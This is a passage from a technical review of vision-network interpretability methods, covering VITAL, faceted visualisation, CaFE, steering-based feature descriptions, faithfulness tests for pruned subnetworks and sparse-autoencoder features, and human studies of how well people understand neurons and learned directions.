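*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) uses about 50 reference images, such as the patches that most excite a neuron. Instead of maximising the activation, it makes the picture produce activations distributed like those of the references in the layers before that neuron. For each channel, the program sorts the activations from the picture and from each reference, averages the reference values at each rank, and compares each average with the picture's value at that rank.

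For example, suppose a channel's activations at four positions in the picture are (1, 5, 2, 0), and the sorted reference average is (0, 0, 3, 4). The targets for the four positions are (0, 4, 3, 0). Ordinary maximisation might raise all four activations, which helps explain why its pictures often repeat one pattern everywhere. For neurons inside the network, VITAL first multiplies each activation by its relevance to the chosen neuron, calculated with LRP. This reduces the influence of features such as grass behind an animal, which activate many channels but may not affect the neuron.

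Across 90 ResNet50 neurons, VITAL's pictures scored an AUC of 0.56 against the 50 photographs that most excited each neuron. This means that a VITAL picture excited the neuron more strongly than a randomly chosen photograph from that set about 56 per cent of the time. MACO's pictures did so only 26 per cent of the time, so MACO's constraints can keep a picture's activation well below that of real photographs.

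VITAL can also show a neuron's facets without changing the network. Görgün and colleagues took 1,000 patches for a ResNet50 channel, grouped them with k-means and made a picture from each group. The pictures for channel 485 showed a burrito and a dog's body, and those for channel 1524 showed a submarine, a bottle of lotion and a bulbul (a songbird). PURE's groups could supply reference images in the same way.

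### How a prior can hide a mixture

A prior is anything in the method that favours some pictures over others before the neuron has any influence. A strong prior can produce a clean picture even when the neuron's concepts are still mixed. The invented neuron with weights (2, 2, 1) has an activation of 7 on both the matchstick photograph and the flame photograph. If the prior allows only images like these two, the search returns one or the other, depending on where it starts, and the picture shows only one of the neuron's two facets.

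Generative networks trained on photographs are the strongest priors in common use. Fel and colleagues avoid them because a viewer can't tell which parts of the picture came from the network under study and which came from the generator.

VITAL doesn't use a generator, but how recognisable its pictures are depends on the reference images. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 images from other classes to the references for each class, CLIP's accuracy at recognising the pictures fell from 66.6 to 47.3 per cent. But ResNet50, the network they were visualising, still gave almost all of the pictures the intended label.

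This also affects one of their studies, in which 58 participants rated VITAL's pictures of inner neurons as closer than MACO's to the patches that excite those neurons. VITAL uses such patches as its references, so some resemblance is built in.

To test whether separation improved a picture, researchers should use the same prior, transformations and number of steps before and after. Hesse and colleagues used MACO for both the original clock-and-cauliflower channel and its two subunits, so the cleaner pictures are reasonable evidence that the split worked. The faint cauliflower left in the clock picture is also informative, and a stronger prior might have hidden it.

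The VITAL examples do not allow this comparison, because Görgün and colleagues visualised the whole channel with MACO and its facets with VITAL. A VITAL picture made from all of the channel's patches together would have shown how much of the improvement came from the grouping.

### Steering the search towards one facet

CLIP's image network has neurons that respond to a subject in several forms. One responds to Spider-Man in costume, to drawings of him and to the written word "spider". *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) introduced faceted feature visualisation to show these forms separately.

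They start with a theme, such as faces or text, and collect images of it. They then train a linear classifier to distinguish these images from ordinary photographs, using the activations g(x) of an earlier layer. If w holds the classifier's weights, the search maximises

f(x) + Σᵢ wᵢ gᵢ(x) ∂f/∂gᵢ

PURE uses the product gᵢ ∂f/∂gᵢ to measure how much an earlier neuron contributed. The added term therefore rewards pictures that activate the chosen neuron through inputs typical of the theme.

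For the invented neuron, suppose the classifier for a matchstick theme has a weight of 4 on the matchstick input and zero on the others. The best input of length 1 then changes from the blend (0.67, 0.67, 0.33) to (0.98, 0.20, 0.10), which is mostly matchstick. The neuron's activation falls from 3 to 2.44, although its weights have not changed.

The derivative in the formula keeps the search from adding a theme that the neuron does not respond to. Suppose the theme is sky, which has no effect on this neuron. The derivative with respect to sky is zero, so the added term is zero and the picture stays the same. If the search added four times the sky input without the derivative, the best picture would be mostly sky, with a value of 0.8 for that input.

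The main limitation is that a person chooses the themes. Faceted visualisation can show how a neuron responds to text or faces, but it will not reveal a facet that nobody thought to try. Clustering the neuron's images is better for finding unexpected facets.

### Using real images instead

Crops of the top-activating images are easier to produce than optimised images and contain only content from the original images. But if one facet excites the neuron much more than the others, all the top-activating images may show that facet. A tight crop can also remove context that the neuron's activation depends on.

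Sampling images from the whole activation range helps reveal a neuron's weaker facets. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* applies this method to a CLIP neuron that responds to Donald Trump, using about 650 hand-labelled images to estimate how common each category was at each level of activation. At activations above 30 standard deviations, more than 90 per cent of the images related to Trump. The neuron responded more weakly to people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence, and negatively to video games such as Fortnite. The top-activating images alone would not have shown these responses. Labelling takes time, and rare categories can still be missing or have only a few examples.

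In vision transformers, an SAE feature from an early layer may be active in only one small patch, so whole images can be uninformative. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* therefore shows the most active patches as well as the images they came from. It uses real images rather than optimised ones, citing evidence that optimised images are less effective in transformers and tend to be harder to interpret.

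The most active patch can also be misleading. Attention lets a patch collect information from anywhere in the image, so a feature may be active at one patch because of something elsewhere.

### Tracing an SAE feature back to the image

*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) presents CaFE, a method for finding the image patches that cause a feature to activate. CaFE starts at the position where the feature is active and passes the activation back through the SAE's encoder and then the transformer, using a version of LRP adapted to attention. This gives every image patch a score.

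The researchers trained a Matryoshka SAE on each layer of a large CLIP transformer, using 500 million patches per SAE. One feature, which they called "Despair", was most active on a patch of floor in the background, but using CaFE, they traced this activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the photograph. They also found that the feature was active only when the pills appeared with a frowning face.

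To check the scores, they ran an insertion test that measured the feature's activation instead of the network's confidence in a label. The activation recovered faster when they added patches in CaFE's order than when they added the most active patches first. CaFE also did better with the adapted LRP than with three other attribution methods. This is good evidence that CaFE finds patches that matter, although the test has the usual problem with partly blank images.

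Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Features whose most active patches did not match their causes were rare before layer 9 and peaked at about 14 per cent in layer 22. Because only 100 features were checked per layer, the true share in layer 22 could plausibly be from 8 to 22 per cent. These features may also not be typical of the rest, because the first features in a Matryoshka SAE belong to its smallest nested dictionary.

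For most features, the active patches seem to be a reasonable guide to what caused the activation. CaFE is most useful for abstract features in late layers, but it explains one image at a time, so a researcher still has to work out what the explanations have in common.

### Asking a language model what it sees

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, produce a description instead of a picture. They use a vision-language model, in which an image network passes its output to a language model. They give it a plain white image and add a feature's decoder direction dᵢ to the activations h at every position in one layer:

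h ← h + α dᵢ

The number α sets the strength. The language model is then asked to describe what is in the image. This takes one run per feature and needs no photographs once the SAE is trained.

They tested the method on Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B, using SAEs with 8,192 features. For comparison, they gave the same language model the five photographs that most activated each feature, with the inactive patches covered. They also combined the two methods by adding the feature's direction while the model processed those photographs.

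Each description was scored by giving it to an image generator and measuring how strongly the generated images activated the feature. The AUROC in the table is the probability that a generated image activates the feature more than a random photograph does. The overlap score compares the patches where the feature is active with the region that a segmentation model finds from the description. These results are for 1,000 features from Gemma 3.

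| Source of the description | AUROC | Average activation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a white image | 0.691 | 0.353 | 0.204 |
| Top five photographs | 0.740 | 0.365 | 0.206 |
| Both | 0.806 | 0.518 | 0.209 |
| Steering with a random direction | 0.439 | 0.008 | 0.149 |
| Steering with shuffled feature directions | 0.448 | 0.008 | 0.138 |

The two controls show that the descriptions depend on the feature and not just on the prompt. They are important because the largest version of Gemma 3 described a bird in flight when given the white image without steering. Steering alone did worse than photographs, but combining them worked best. InternVL3 gave the same ranking, with AUROCs of 0.655 for steering, 0.768 for photographs and 0.823 for the combination.

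Steering can help when the top photographs share something irrelevant. For one feature, the photographs led to the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering led to a description of thin, tangled branches with berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features with the largest difference in overlap between the two methods. When they marked the active regions with heatmaps, the method based on photographs described a background feature as an animal in 125 cases. (Their table gives 47.7 per cent for Gemma 3, but 125 out of 300 is 41.7 per cent.) Covering the inactive patches reduced this to 23 cases. Much of the problem can therefore be avoided without steering.

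Steering shows how later layers respond to a feature, whereas an optimised picture shows what activates it, and the two can differ. Steering also can't distinguish a neuron's subunits, because later layers receive only their sum. On a white image, for example, adding 5 to the matchstick subunit has the same effect as adding 5 to the flame subunit.

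## Checking that the separated part is faithful to the original network

A researcher who calls a pruned network, a subunit or an SAE feature faithful to the dense model could mean three things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | What can still be wrong after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The decomposed model gives the same output on the images used to build it | Compare activations on those images | The agreement may not extend to other inputs |
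| It gives the same output on other inputs | Compare activations on new photographs, unusual images and optimised pictures | The parts may divide the computation arbitrarily |
| Its parts match computations that the dense model really uses | Change the corresponding activations or weights in the dense model and see whether the predicted effect follows | The result may hold only for the images tested, and people may misname the part |

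Agreement on the chosen images is the easiest to test, but it proves little. In the SPADE example, the weights (0, 0, 7) exactly reproduce the invented neuron's activation on a single matchstick photograph, even though they give matchsticks no influence.

Hamblin and colleagues used the same 2,000 images to score the kernels and to measure how well the resulting subnetworks preserved a channel. They also used the absolute value of the correlation, so a subnetwork whose activations fell whenever the original's rose would have scored just as well. Neither choice is likely to have mattered much, because their method can't change any surviving weight, which leaves little room to overfit 2,000 varied photographs, but they could easily have tested on new ones.

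### Why optimised pictures are a hard test

An optimised picture is unlike any of the photographs used for pruning. If pruning has changed the neuron's response to some unusual kind of image, the search for a higher activation can easily produce an image of that kind. A prior reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Suppose the invented neuron, with weights (2, 2, 1) for matchsticks, flames and texture, also has an inhibitory fourth input with weight −3. This input is zero on the matchstick photograph and all its altered copies, so SPADE can remove the weight without adding any error, even though it is the largest of the four in magnitude. The pruned neuron again has weights (2, 0, 1) for the first three inputs, and its weight for the fourth is now 0.

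When the search adjusts pixels to make a stronger matchstick, it may also activate the inhibitory input. In the pruned network, this does not lower the activation. A picture that produces the inputs (0.89, 0, 0.45, 0.5) has an activation of 2.24 in the pruned network, but only 2.24 − 1.5 = 0.74 in the dense model.

Real neurons have this kind of inhibition. Hamblin and colleagues found that right-angled corners inhibited AlexNet's concentric-circle channel at every size and orientation they tested. Subnetworks for corners at different angles shared less than a tenth of their kernels. If pruning for an arc removed the kernels that detect corners, a picture optimised in the remaining subnetwork could contain corners that would inhibit the original channel.

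Hamblin and colleagues made the pictures in their circuit diagrams from the pruned subnetwork so that the pictures would match the kernels shown. This is sensible for explaining the diagram, but it doesn't show how the original channel would respond to the same pictures.

### Running the picture through the dense model

A simple check is to feed the finished picture back into the dense model and record the neuron's activation. The table shows this activation for three pictures. The last column gives the cosine similarity between each picture's contribution vector in the dense neuron and the matchstick photograph's.

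| Picture | Activation in the pruned network | Activation in the dense model | Similarity of contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best input for the pruned neuron | 2.24 | 2.24 | 1.00 |
| The same with 0.5 of the inhibitory input | 2.24 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Best input for the dense neuron, a blend | 1.67 | 3.00 | 0.72 |

The first picture passes. Its activation of 2.24 is as much as we could expect from a matchstick picture, since the real matchstick photograph gives 2.21 when scaled to length 1. The highest possible activation for an input of that length is 3, but only a blend of both facets can reach it, so real photographs of the same facet are a better standard. The second picture fails because most of its activation disappears in the dense model.

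A high activation in the dense model is not enough to show that a picture is good, because the blend has the highest activation of the three and meaningless noise can also excite a neuron strongly. Comparing the contributions helps show whether the picture excites the neuron through the same inputs as real photographs of the facet.

Published uses of this check on pictures from pruned networks are hard to find, although it takes only one run of the dense model per picture. The most similar work applies it to saliency maps, as Moakhar and colleagues did in their insertion and deletion tests, or to other kinds of pruned network.

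*Lost in Pruning* (2021) made a similar comparison using 2,000 small photographs. It kept the 10 per cent of pixels in each photograph that were most informative for one network, then measured other networks' confidence in the correct class. Pruned networks were generally more similar to their parent than a separately trained network was. This is encouraging, but the test used parts of real photographs rather than optimised pictures.

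*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) optimised small changes to a photograph's pixels in networks pruned for that photograph. It judged the changes with ROAR, a test that removes the pixels ranked as important, retrains the network and measures how far accuracy falls. Changes optimised in the unpruned network produced the smallest fall, so pruning seems to have led the search to more important pixels. However, ROAR doesn't measure how the unpruned network responds to the changed photograph.

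If a picture fails the feed-back check, a researcher could add it to the images used for pruning and prune again. The inhibitory input would be active on the added picture, so removing its weight would add error. The new picture might fail for a different reason, and the researcher would have to repeat the process.

### Simplified models that failed on new inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues showed in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) that a simplified model can match the original on familiar inputs but diverge from it on new ones. They worked with small text transformers, which let them control exactly what was new about each test.

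The first task was to close brackets correctly in sequences such as "([]){}", with 20 types of bracket. The training set had 200,000 sequences with brackets nested up to ten deep. The original two-layer model was perfect on new sequences whose arrangement of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. It was nearly perfect on new arrangements and about 75 per cent accurate on deeper nesting.

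Friedman and colleagues then simplified the model's second attention layer, which searches earlier positions for the bracket that needs closing. Attention compares two lists of numbers, a query from the current position and a key from each earlier one. They collected these lists from 1,000 training sequences and found the few directions along which the lists varied most. They kept only those directions and left the rest of the model unchanged.

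With just four directions, the simplified model almost always made the same prediction as the original on familiar arrangements, but it often differed on new ones, which the original still got right. Replacing each query and key with the nearest of a few cluster centres caused the same problem.

The errors suggest that the strongest directions recorded coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which was often enough for familiar sequences. New sequences required finer distinctions that varied less and that the simplification had discarded.

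A third simplification made the layer attend only to the best-matching position. It matched the original closely on new arrangements but did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting. A researcher studying only this simplified model would have overestimated what the original could do. So a simplification that is faithful on one kind of new input may not be faithful on another.

The problem also appeared, less consistently, in four-layer models that predicted the next character of computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained them on Java and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but deeper nesting in Java made no noticeable difference. The worst case was an attention head that helps copy names from earlier in the code. With this head simplified, the model's predictions of repeated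 names matched the original's 75 per cent of the time in Java and as little as 61 per cent in another language.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification to more varied data might help in some cases, which supports adding failed pictures to the images used for pruning. But a feature that is weak in the fitting data could still disappear. They used small models and didn't prune weights or study images, so we can't estimate the size of the gap for SPADE from their figures. If anything, SPADE's task is harder, because it fits the weights to copies of a single photograph, and an optimised picture differs more from that photograph than PHP does from Java.

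### When the dense model's own pictures mislead

The feed-back check treats the dense model's response to a picture as ground truth, but that response may have little to do with how the model processes photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Don't trust your eyes* by building networks with deliberately misleading feature visualisations.

Geirhos and colleagues added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that contains a classifier for telling photographs from optimised images. The circuit passes on the activation of a feather-detecting neuron when the input is a photograph, and that of a doughnut neuron when it is an optimised image. The resulting unit responds to feathers in photographs, but optimising an image to activate it produces a doughnut. Using such circuits, they rearranged the optimised images for the network's entire final layer, while its accuracy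 fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. With a small change to the design, they made a unit's optimised image show the Mona Lisa.

A second method needed no classifier. Optimised images usually excite a neuron far more than photographs do, so Geirhos and colleagues added units that stay at zero until the neuron's activation exceeds any value seen on photographs. This gave all 512 units in one ResNet-50 layer almost the same optimised image without changing the network's accuracy.

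These pictures would pass the feed-back check, because the altered network does respond to them. Pruning might even improve them. Hamblin and colleagues' method gives a score of zero to a unit that stays at zero on every photograph, so it would remove that unit before the search begins. Moakhar and colleagues leave testing whether SPADE can overcome this kind of deception to future work.

Few researchers will meet a network that someone has sabotaged, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. They made a picture for each class neuron and compared the activations it produced in every layer with those produced by photographs. If s is the average rank correlation between two sets of activations, their normalised score is

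score = (s for picture and same-class photographs − s for photographs of different classes) / (s for photographs of the same class − s for photographs of different classes)

A score of 1 means that the picture of a cat is as similar to cat photographs as they are to each other, and a score of 0 means that it is no more similar to them than a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza is. The scores were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose in the last third.

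This is a serious problem for the idea that such pictures show how the network recognises a cat. But the measure includes every channel in a layer, even those that don't affect the cat neuron. Photographs of aeroplanes, for example, may produce similar activations partly because they share a blue sky, which a picture of an aeroplane doesn't need. Comparing contribution vectors instead would show whether the picture and the photographs excite the neuron through different inputs. The main test also used only one method of making pictures. VITAL, which matches a picture's activations in earlier layers to those of real image patches, was designed to reduce such differences.

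Geirhos and colleagues also proved that a neuron's best and worst inputs, and its activations on them, aren't generally enough to predict its response to any other input. Suppose every input lies between 0 and 1. Neurons with weights (2, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 3) both reach their maximum of 5 at (1, 1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0, 0). But on texture alone, (0, 0, 1), the first neuron's activation is 1 and the second's is 3. So we can't even tell from the two extremes whether texture puts a neuron closer to its maximum or its minimum.

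The proof shows that no guarantee can hold for all networks, but pictures of a particular network can still be useful. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always looking at real images as well. Stevens and colleagues cite the paper when they argue that researchers should test what a feature does by changing it inside the model.

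### Exact sums that separate nothing

DUNE avoids the problem of new inputs, because its sums are exact even for optimised pictures. But so are those of any other division of the weights w. We can choose any list v and write

w = (½w + v) + (½w − v)

The table shows three choices of v for the original neuron with weights (2, 2, 1). Removing a subunit means subtracting its activation before the ReLU.

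| v | The two subunits | Their activations on the matchstick photograph | Neuron without the first subunit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 0) | (2, 0, 0.5) and (0, 2, 0.5) | 6.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 for matchstick, 6.5 for flame |
| (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0.5) and (1, 1, 0.5) | 3.5 and 3.5 | 3.5 for matchstick, 3.5 for flame |
| (4, −1, −0.5) | (5, 0, 0) and (−3, 2, 1) | 15 and −8 | 0 for matchstick, 7 for flame |

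All three divisions recover 100 per cent of the neuron's variation, as measured by R². The first, DUNE's own, separates the facets. The second gives two half-strength copies of the neuron, each with the same blended picture as the original.

The third division overstates the matchstick input's contribution, although it looks excellent by some measures. One subunit has a perfectly clean picture of a matchstick, and removing that subunit eliminates the response to matchsticks without affecting flames. But its activation is 15, while the whole neuron only reached 7, so the other subunit has to cancel the excess. Setting the matchstick input to zero in the dense model lowers the activation by 6, which is all that this input contributed. DUNE cannot produce this division, because it gives each subunit between none and all of the original weight.

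However, *DUNE* doesn't entirely rule out the half-strength copies. If no group of contribution vectors clearly won any input, all the subunits would be identical. Exactness ensures that nothing is missing, but showing that the parts are meaningful requires other evidence.

Pruning has a similar problem when the network contains duplicates. Suppose the layer below has two matchstick detectors that always have the same activation, and our neuron gives each a weight of 1. SPADE could remove one and raise the other's weight to 2. The pruned neuron would have the right activation on every image of a matchstick, and its picture would pass the feed-back check. But the pruned network would wrongly suggest that the response depends on a single detector. Switching off the remaining detector would lower the activation on the matchstick photograph from 7 to 1 in the pruned network, but only from 7 to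 4 in the dense model.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on random networks

SAE features can also look meaningful without matching anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained SAEs on the ordinary models and on versions with random weights. For two of the random versions, they drew new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, but in one of these they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word. Another version used the weights from before training.

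For each of 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a description based on passages that activated the feature. The model was then given passages with some words marked and used the description to judge whether the marked words activated the feature. The score was the AUROC of these judgments, which is 0.5 for guessing.

In many settings, features from random models scored about as well as those from trained models, particularly when the models were large. As a control, Heap and colleagues also gave a trained model random numbers in place of each word, so that no word had a consistent meaning. Features from this control scored close to chance, which suggests that the score detects some structure, but it doesn't show whether the network learned that structure.

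The structure may come from the data. If x is a mixture of a few sparse features z, so that x = Dz, then multiplying x by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same sparse features are still present, in new directions, even if W is random, so an SAE can find them although the network has done nothing useful with them. In simulations, random networks with ReLU steps sometimes made their inputs look sparser. Heap and colleagues did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

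The score had missed a difference between trained and random models. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if they represented more abstract concepts, while in random models most features responded to only one or a few words, even in later layers.

Other results are more favourable to SAEs. Bricken and colleagues found that a similar score clearly separated trained from random one-layer models, and Heap and colleagues saw a larger gap in their smallest models. Heap and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of transformers trained on chess games, which found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that sparse patterns in language tend to match meanings, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight's fork need not be rare. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs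 learn nothing from trained models.

The experiment did not include image networks, but photographs also have sparse structure. Heap and colleagues cite work from the 1990s that described images as combinations of a few elements from a large set. An SAE feature for fur or stripes could therefore partly reflect the photographs themselves. Similarity among its top-activating images would not rule this out.

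### Controls

Shuffling the images tests whether a separation depends on what the images show. The mixed terrier and cylinder groups provided this control for pruning, and it would also work for additive splits. If we shuffle the matchstick and flame photographs before forming groups, both groups have the same average contributions, and DUNE returns two copies of (1, 1, 0.5). The real subunits should score clearly higher than these copies on any measure of interpretability.

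To test whether the result depends on training, researchers should repeat the entire procedure, including any clustering or SAE training, on a network with random weights of the same typical size as the original's. If the resulting parts look as coherent as those from the trained network, coherence is not evidence of a learned computation. This comparison is less useful for measures based on the network's accuracy, because a random network has almost no accuracy to preserve.

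Repeating the procedure on the same network shows which details depend on chance. For SPADE, this would mean making new altered copies of the photograph, pruning again and starting the visualisation from different noise. For DUNE or an SAE, it would mean changing both the photographs and the seed. The comparison should also count parts that appear in only one run. *DUNE* does this by lowering a neuron's stability score when the number of subunits changes. With five subunits in one run and six in another, a similarity of 0.90 becomes about 0.73. Stability is not sufficient evidence of faithfulness either, because a method that always returned half-strength copies would also be stable.

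Intervening in the dense model is the most direct test of whether a part matches a computation that the model uses. Pruning keeps one part and removes the rest, which shows whether the part is enough to produce a response. The reverse experiment removes only that part. For Hamblin and colleagues' terrier-and-cylinder channel, this experiment would delete the kernels found only in the terrier subnetwork from the full AlexNet. The response to terriers should fall much further than the response to cylinders, and deleting an equal number of random kernels from the same layers should have less effect. If the response to terriers survived, the network would have another way to produce it.

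The same approach works for SAE features, as Stevens and colleagues showed with "blue feathers", and for subunits, as in *DUNE*'s caption experiments. Suppressing an unrelated feature or subunit by the same amount would show how much of the effect comes merely from disturbing the layer.

Changing a feature shows what it affects, but not what activates it. Han and colleagues found a feature for a roaring face that activated only when eyes and a nose were present as well as an open mouth. Someone who labelled it "open mouth" could suppress it and see the expected effect, but would be wrong about which photographs activate it. Testing the label requires changing the photograph too, for example by covering the eyes and measuring the feature's activation again.

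## Whether the separated parts are easier for people to understand

A separated part can be faithful to the dense model and still mean nothing to the person looking at it. The most direct test of whether people understand a part is a task they can do only if they understand it. Such tests take time and money, and an SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers mostly rely on automatic scores.

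### Scoring clarity without people

If a neuron, subunit or SAE feature responds to a single concept, the images that excite it should resemble each other. The MonoSemanticity score, which Pach and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, uses a second network to measure this resemblance:

MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

Both sums run over all pairs of different images. Here aₙ is the activation on image n, rescaled so the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and sₙₘ is the cosine similarity between the second network's activations for images n and m.

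Suppose we have two photographs of matchsticks, two of flames and one of a shop, and the shop photograph activates no neurons. The second network gives a similarity of 0.8 to two photographs of the same subject and 0.1 to any other pair.

| Unit | Activations on the five photographs | MS | Top sum divided by the number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented neuron | 7, 7, 7, 7, 0 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
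| Its matchstick subunit | 7, 7, 1, 1, 0 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Matchstick feature from an SAE | 25, 25, 0, 0, 0 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

The score rises as the unit becomes more selective. The last column uses the formula from the first version of the paper, which divides by the number of pairs (ten) instead of the sum of the weights. This reverses the order, because a unit that responds to few images then gets a very low score.

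To check the score, Pach and colleagues recruited 71 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each question showed the 16 top-activating images for each of two units, either original neurons or SAE features, and asked which set looked more similar and focused. Three people answered each of 1,000 questions, and the majority agreed with the score about 83 per cent of the time.

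This average weights large and small score differences equally. People always agreed with the score when the two units' scores differed by more than 0.8, but only 56 per cent of the time when they differed by less than 0.1. The scores of two features from the same SAE typically differ by about 0.2, and people agreed with the score between 66 and 71 per cent of the time for differences of that size. The score therefore works well for distinguishing a very clear feature from a very mixed one, but is less useful for ranking ordinary features.

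Its value also depends heavily on the second network. With DINOv2 in this role, the neurons in CLIP's last layer averaged 0.01 and the features of one SAE averaged 0.23. With a smaller CLIP model, the averages were 0.48 and 0.62. A score of 0.4 would be very good in the first case but below the original neurons' average in the second. The CLIP distances used to evaluate PURE's groups have the same weakness.

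The score hardly distinguishes one original neuron from another. With DINOv2, the best and worst neurons in CLIP's last layer both scored 0.01, although they are unlikely to be equally mixed. Their scores more likely match because these neurons have no ReLU, so an ordinary photograph falls in the middle of the rescaled range and still counts towards the average. An SAE feature is exactly zero on most photographs, which removes them from the average. Part of the SAE's advantage may therefore come from this difference rather than from clearer concepts.

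*DUNE*'s coherence score uses only a unit's top 100 images, so a unit that responds strongly to dogs and weakly to violins could score very well. The MonoSemanticity score includes the weaker responses but gives them little weight. A pair of images at full activation counts 25 times as much as a pair at one-fifth of full activation.

### What people learn from optimised pictures

Several years before these scores, researchers began testing how well people understand single neurons, and optimised pictures did not do especially well. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people images that strongly excite a channel in InceptionV1 and asked them which of two new photographs would also excite it.

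People chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with optimised pictures, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with real photographs. Photographs were better in most layers, for both experts and lay people, and even when participants saw only one example.

People can pass this test by recognising something that tends to appear alongside whatever actually activates the neuron. Zimmermann and others therefore tried a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). Participants had to predict how covering part of a photograph, such as a dog's head, would change a neuron's activation. They were right 68 per cent of the time with optimised pictures and 60 per cent with no pictures. Optimised pictures had no substantial advantage over simpler alternatives such as real photographs. This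 is disappointing because their main strength is supposed to be separating causes from coincidences.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel compared nine networks, using 80 neurons from each. Larger networks, more training data and newer designs did not make the neurons easier to understand. But the researchers explicitly assumed that features line up with single neurons. If a network spreads its features over many neurons, people could do badly on this test even though the features are clear.

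### Neurons compared with learned directions

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested whether people understand learned directions better than neurons. They selected 80 neurons from ResNet50 and 80 from VGG16, an older convolutional network. For each neuron, they collected the 300 images that excited it most and learned ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those images. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the activations A as

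A ≈ ZDᵀ, with no negative numbers in Z or D

Each column of D is a direction, and Z contains the amount of each direction in each image. The direction kept for each neuron was the one that was most often the strongest across the 300 images.

Participants saw nine photographs that strongly excited a neuron or direction, nine contrasting photographs, and two new ones to choose between. Each person worked with only neurons or only directions. Of the 481 people recruited, 392 completed the study successfully.

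| Experiment | People | Correct with neurons | Correct with learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original task | 133 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 130 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 129 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The second and third experiments dealt with a shortcut in the original task. If the contrasting photographs showed monkeys, a participant who didn't understand the neuron could still answer correctly by choosing the new photograph without a monkey. Colin and colleagues therefore chose contrasting photographs from the same categories as the photographs that excited the neuron, or from related ones. With this control, switching from neurons to directions reduced errors on ResNet50 by more than a third. They acknowledge that the control only partly removed the shortcut.

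This is the best direct evidence that separated parts are easier to understand. The directions also affected the network's class scores at least as much as the neurons did, so their clarity can't be explained by their being unimportant to the network. But the study tested only one direction per neuron and did not check whether the ten directions together account for the neuron's activation. Like the concept vectors of O'Mahony and colleagues, each direction describes the response of a whole layer.

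People understood neurons from the two networks about equally well, but they understood ResNet50's directions better than VGG16's. To see how closely the directions line up with neurons, Colin and colleagues calculated

H(d) = (√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

where p is the number of neurons, ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the direction's absolute weights and ‖d‖₂ is its length. H is 1 for a direction that uses a single neuron and 0 for one spread evenly over all of them. The earlier matchstick direction (0.28, 0.96, 0) scores 0.67. The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16, which they interpret as more superposition in ResNet50. Features that are merely rotated away from the neurons would also lower the score.

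### Pointing to a feature and describing it

A more general problem with the two-choice task is that its baseline differs between networks. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) replaced the strongly exciting photographs with ones from the middle of the activation range, which contain almost no information about what excites the unit. People still chose correctly 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer. In the 2023 comparison of nine networks, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and this transformer 80 per cent, but the transformer comes out ahead if we measure each from its own baseline. Learned directions may also have a different baseline from neurons, which would affect the 2024 results.

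The 2026 study therefore used two tasks in which participants could not succeed by ruling out a wrong answer. In both, participants saw an optimised picture of an SAE feature, made with MACO, along with nine of the photographs that activated it most and heatmaps showing where it was active. In one task, they then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In the other, they described the feature in words. The analysis covers 377 people and about 13,400 responses.

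The click score depends on p, the share of the new photograph's pixels with a lower heatmap value than the chosen pixel. If p_μ is the share of pixels below the average value, a click above the average scores

s = 0.5 + 0.5 (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ)

For example, if 70 per cent of the pixels are below average and the clicked pixel ranks above 85 per cent of all pixels, the click scores 0.75. The table shows these scores multiplied by 100. It also shows how similar people's descriptions of the same feature were, and how confident they felt on a scale from 1 to 5.

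| Network | Click score | Similarity of descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Larger transformer trained on labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
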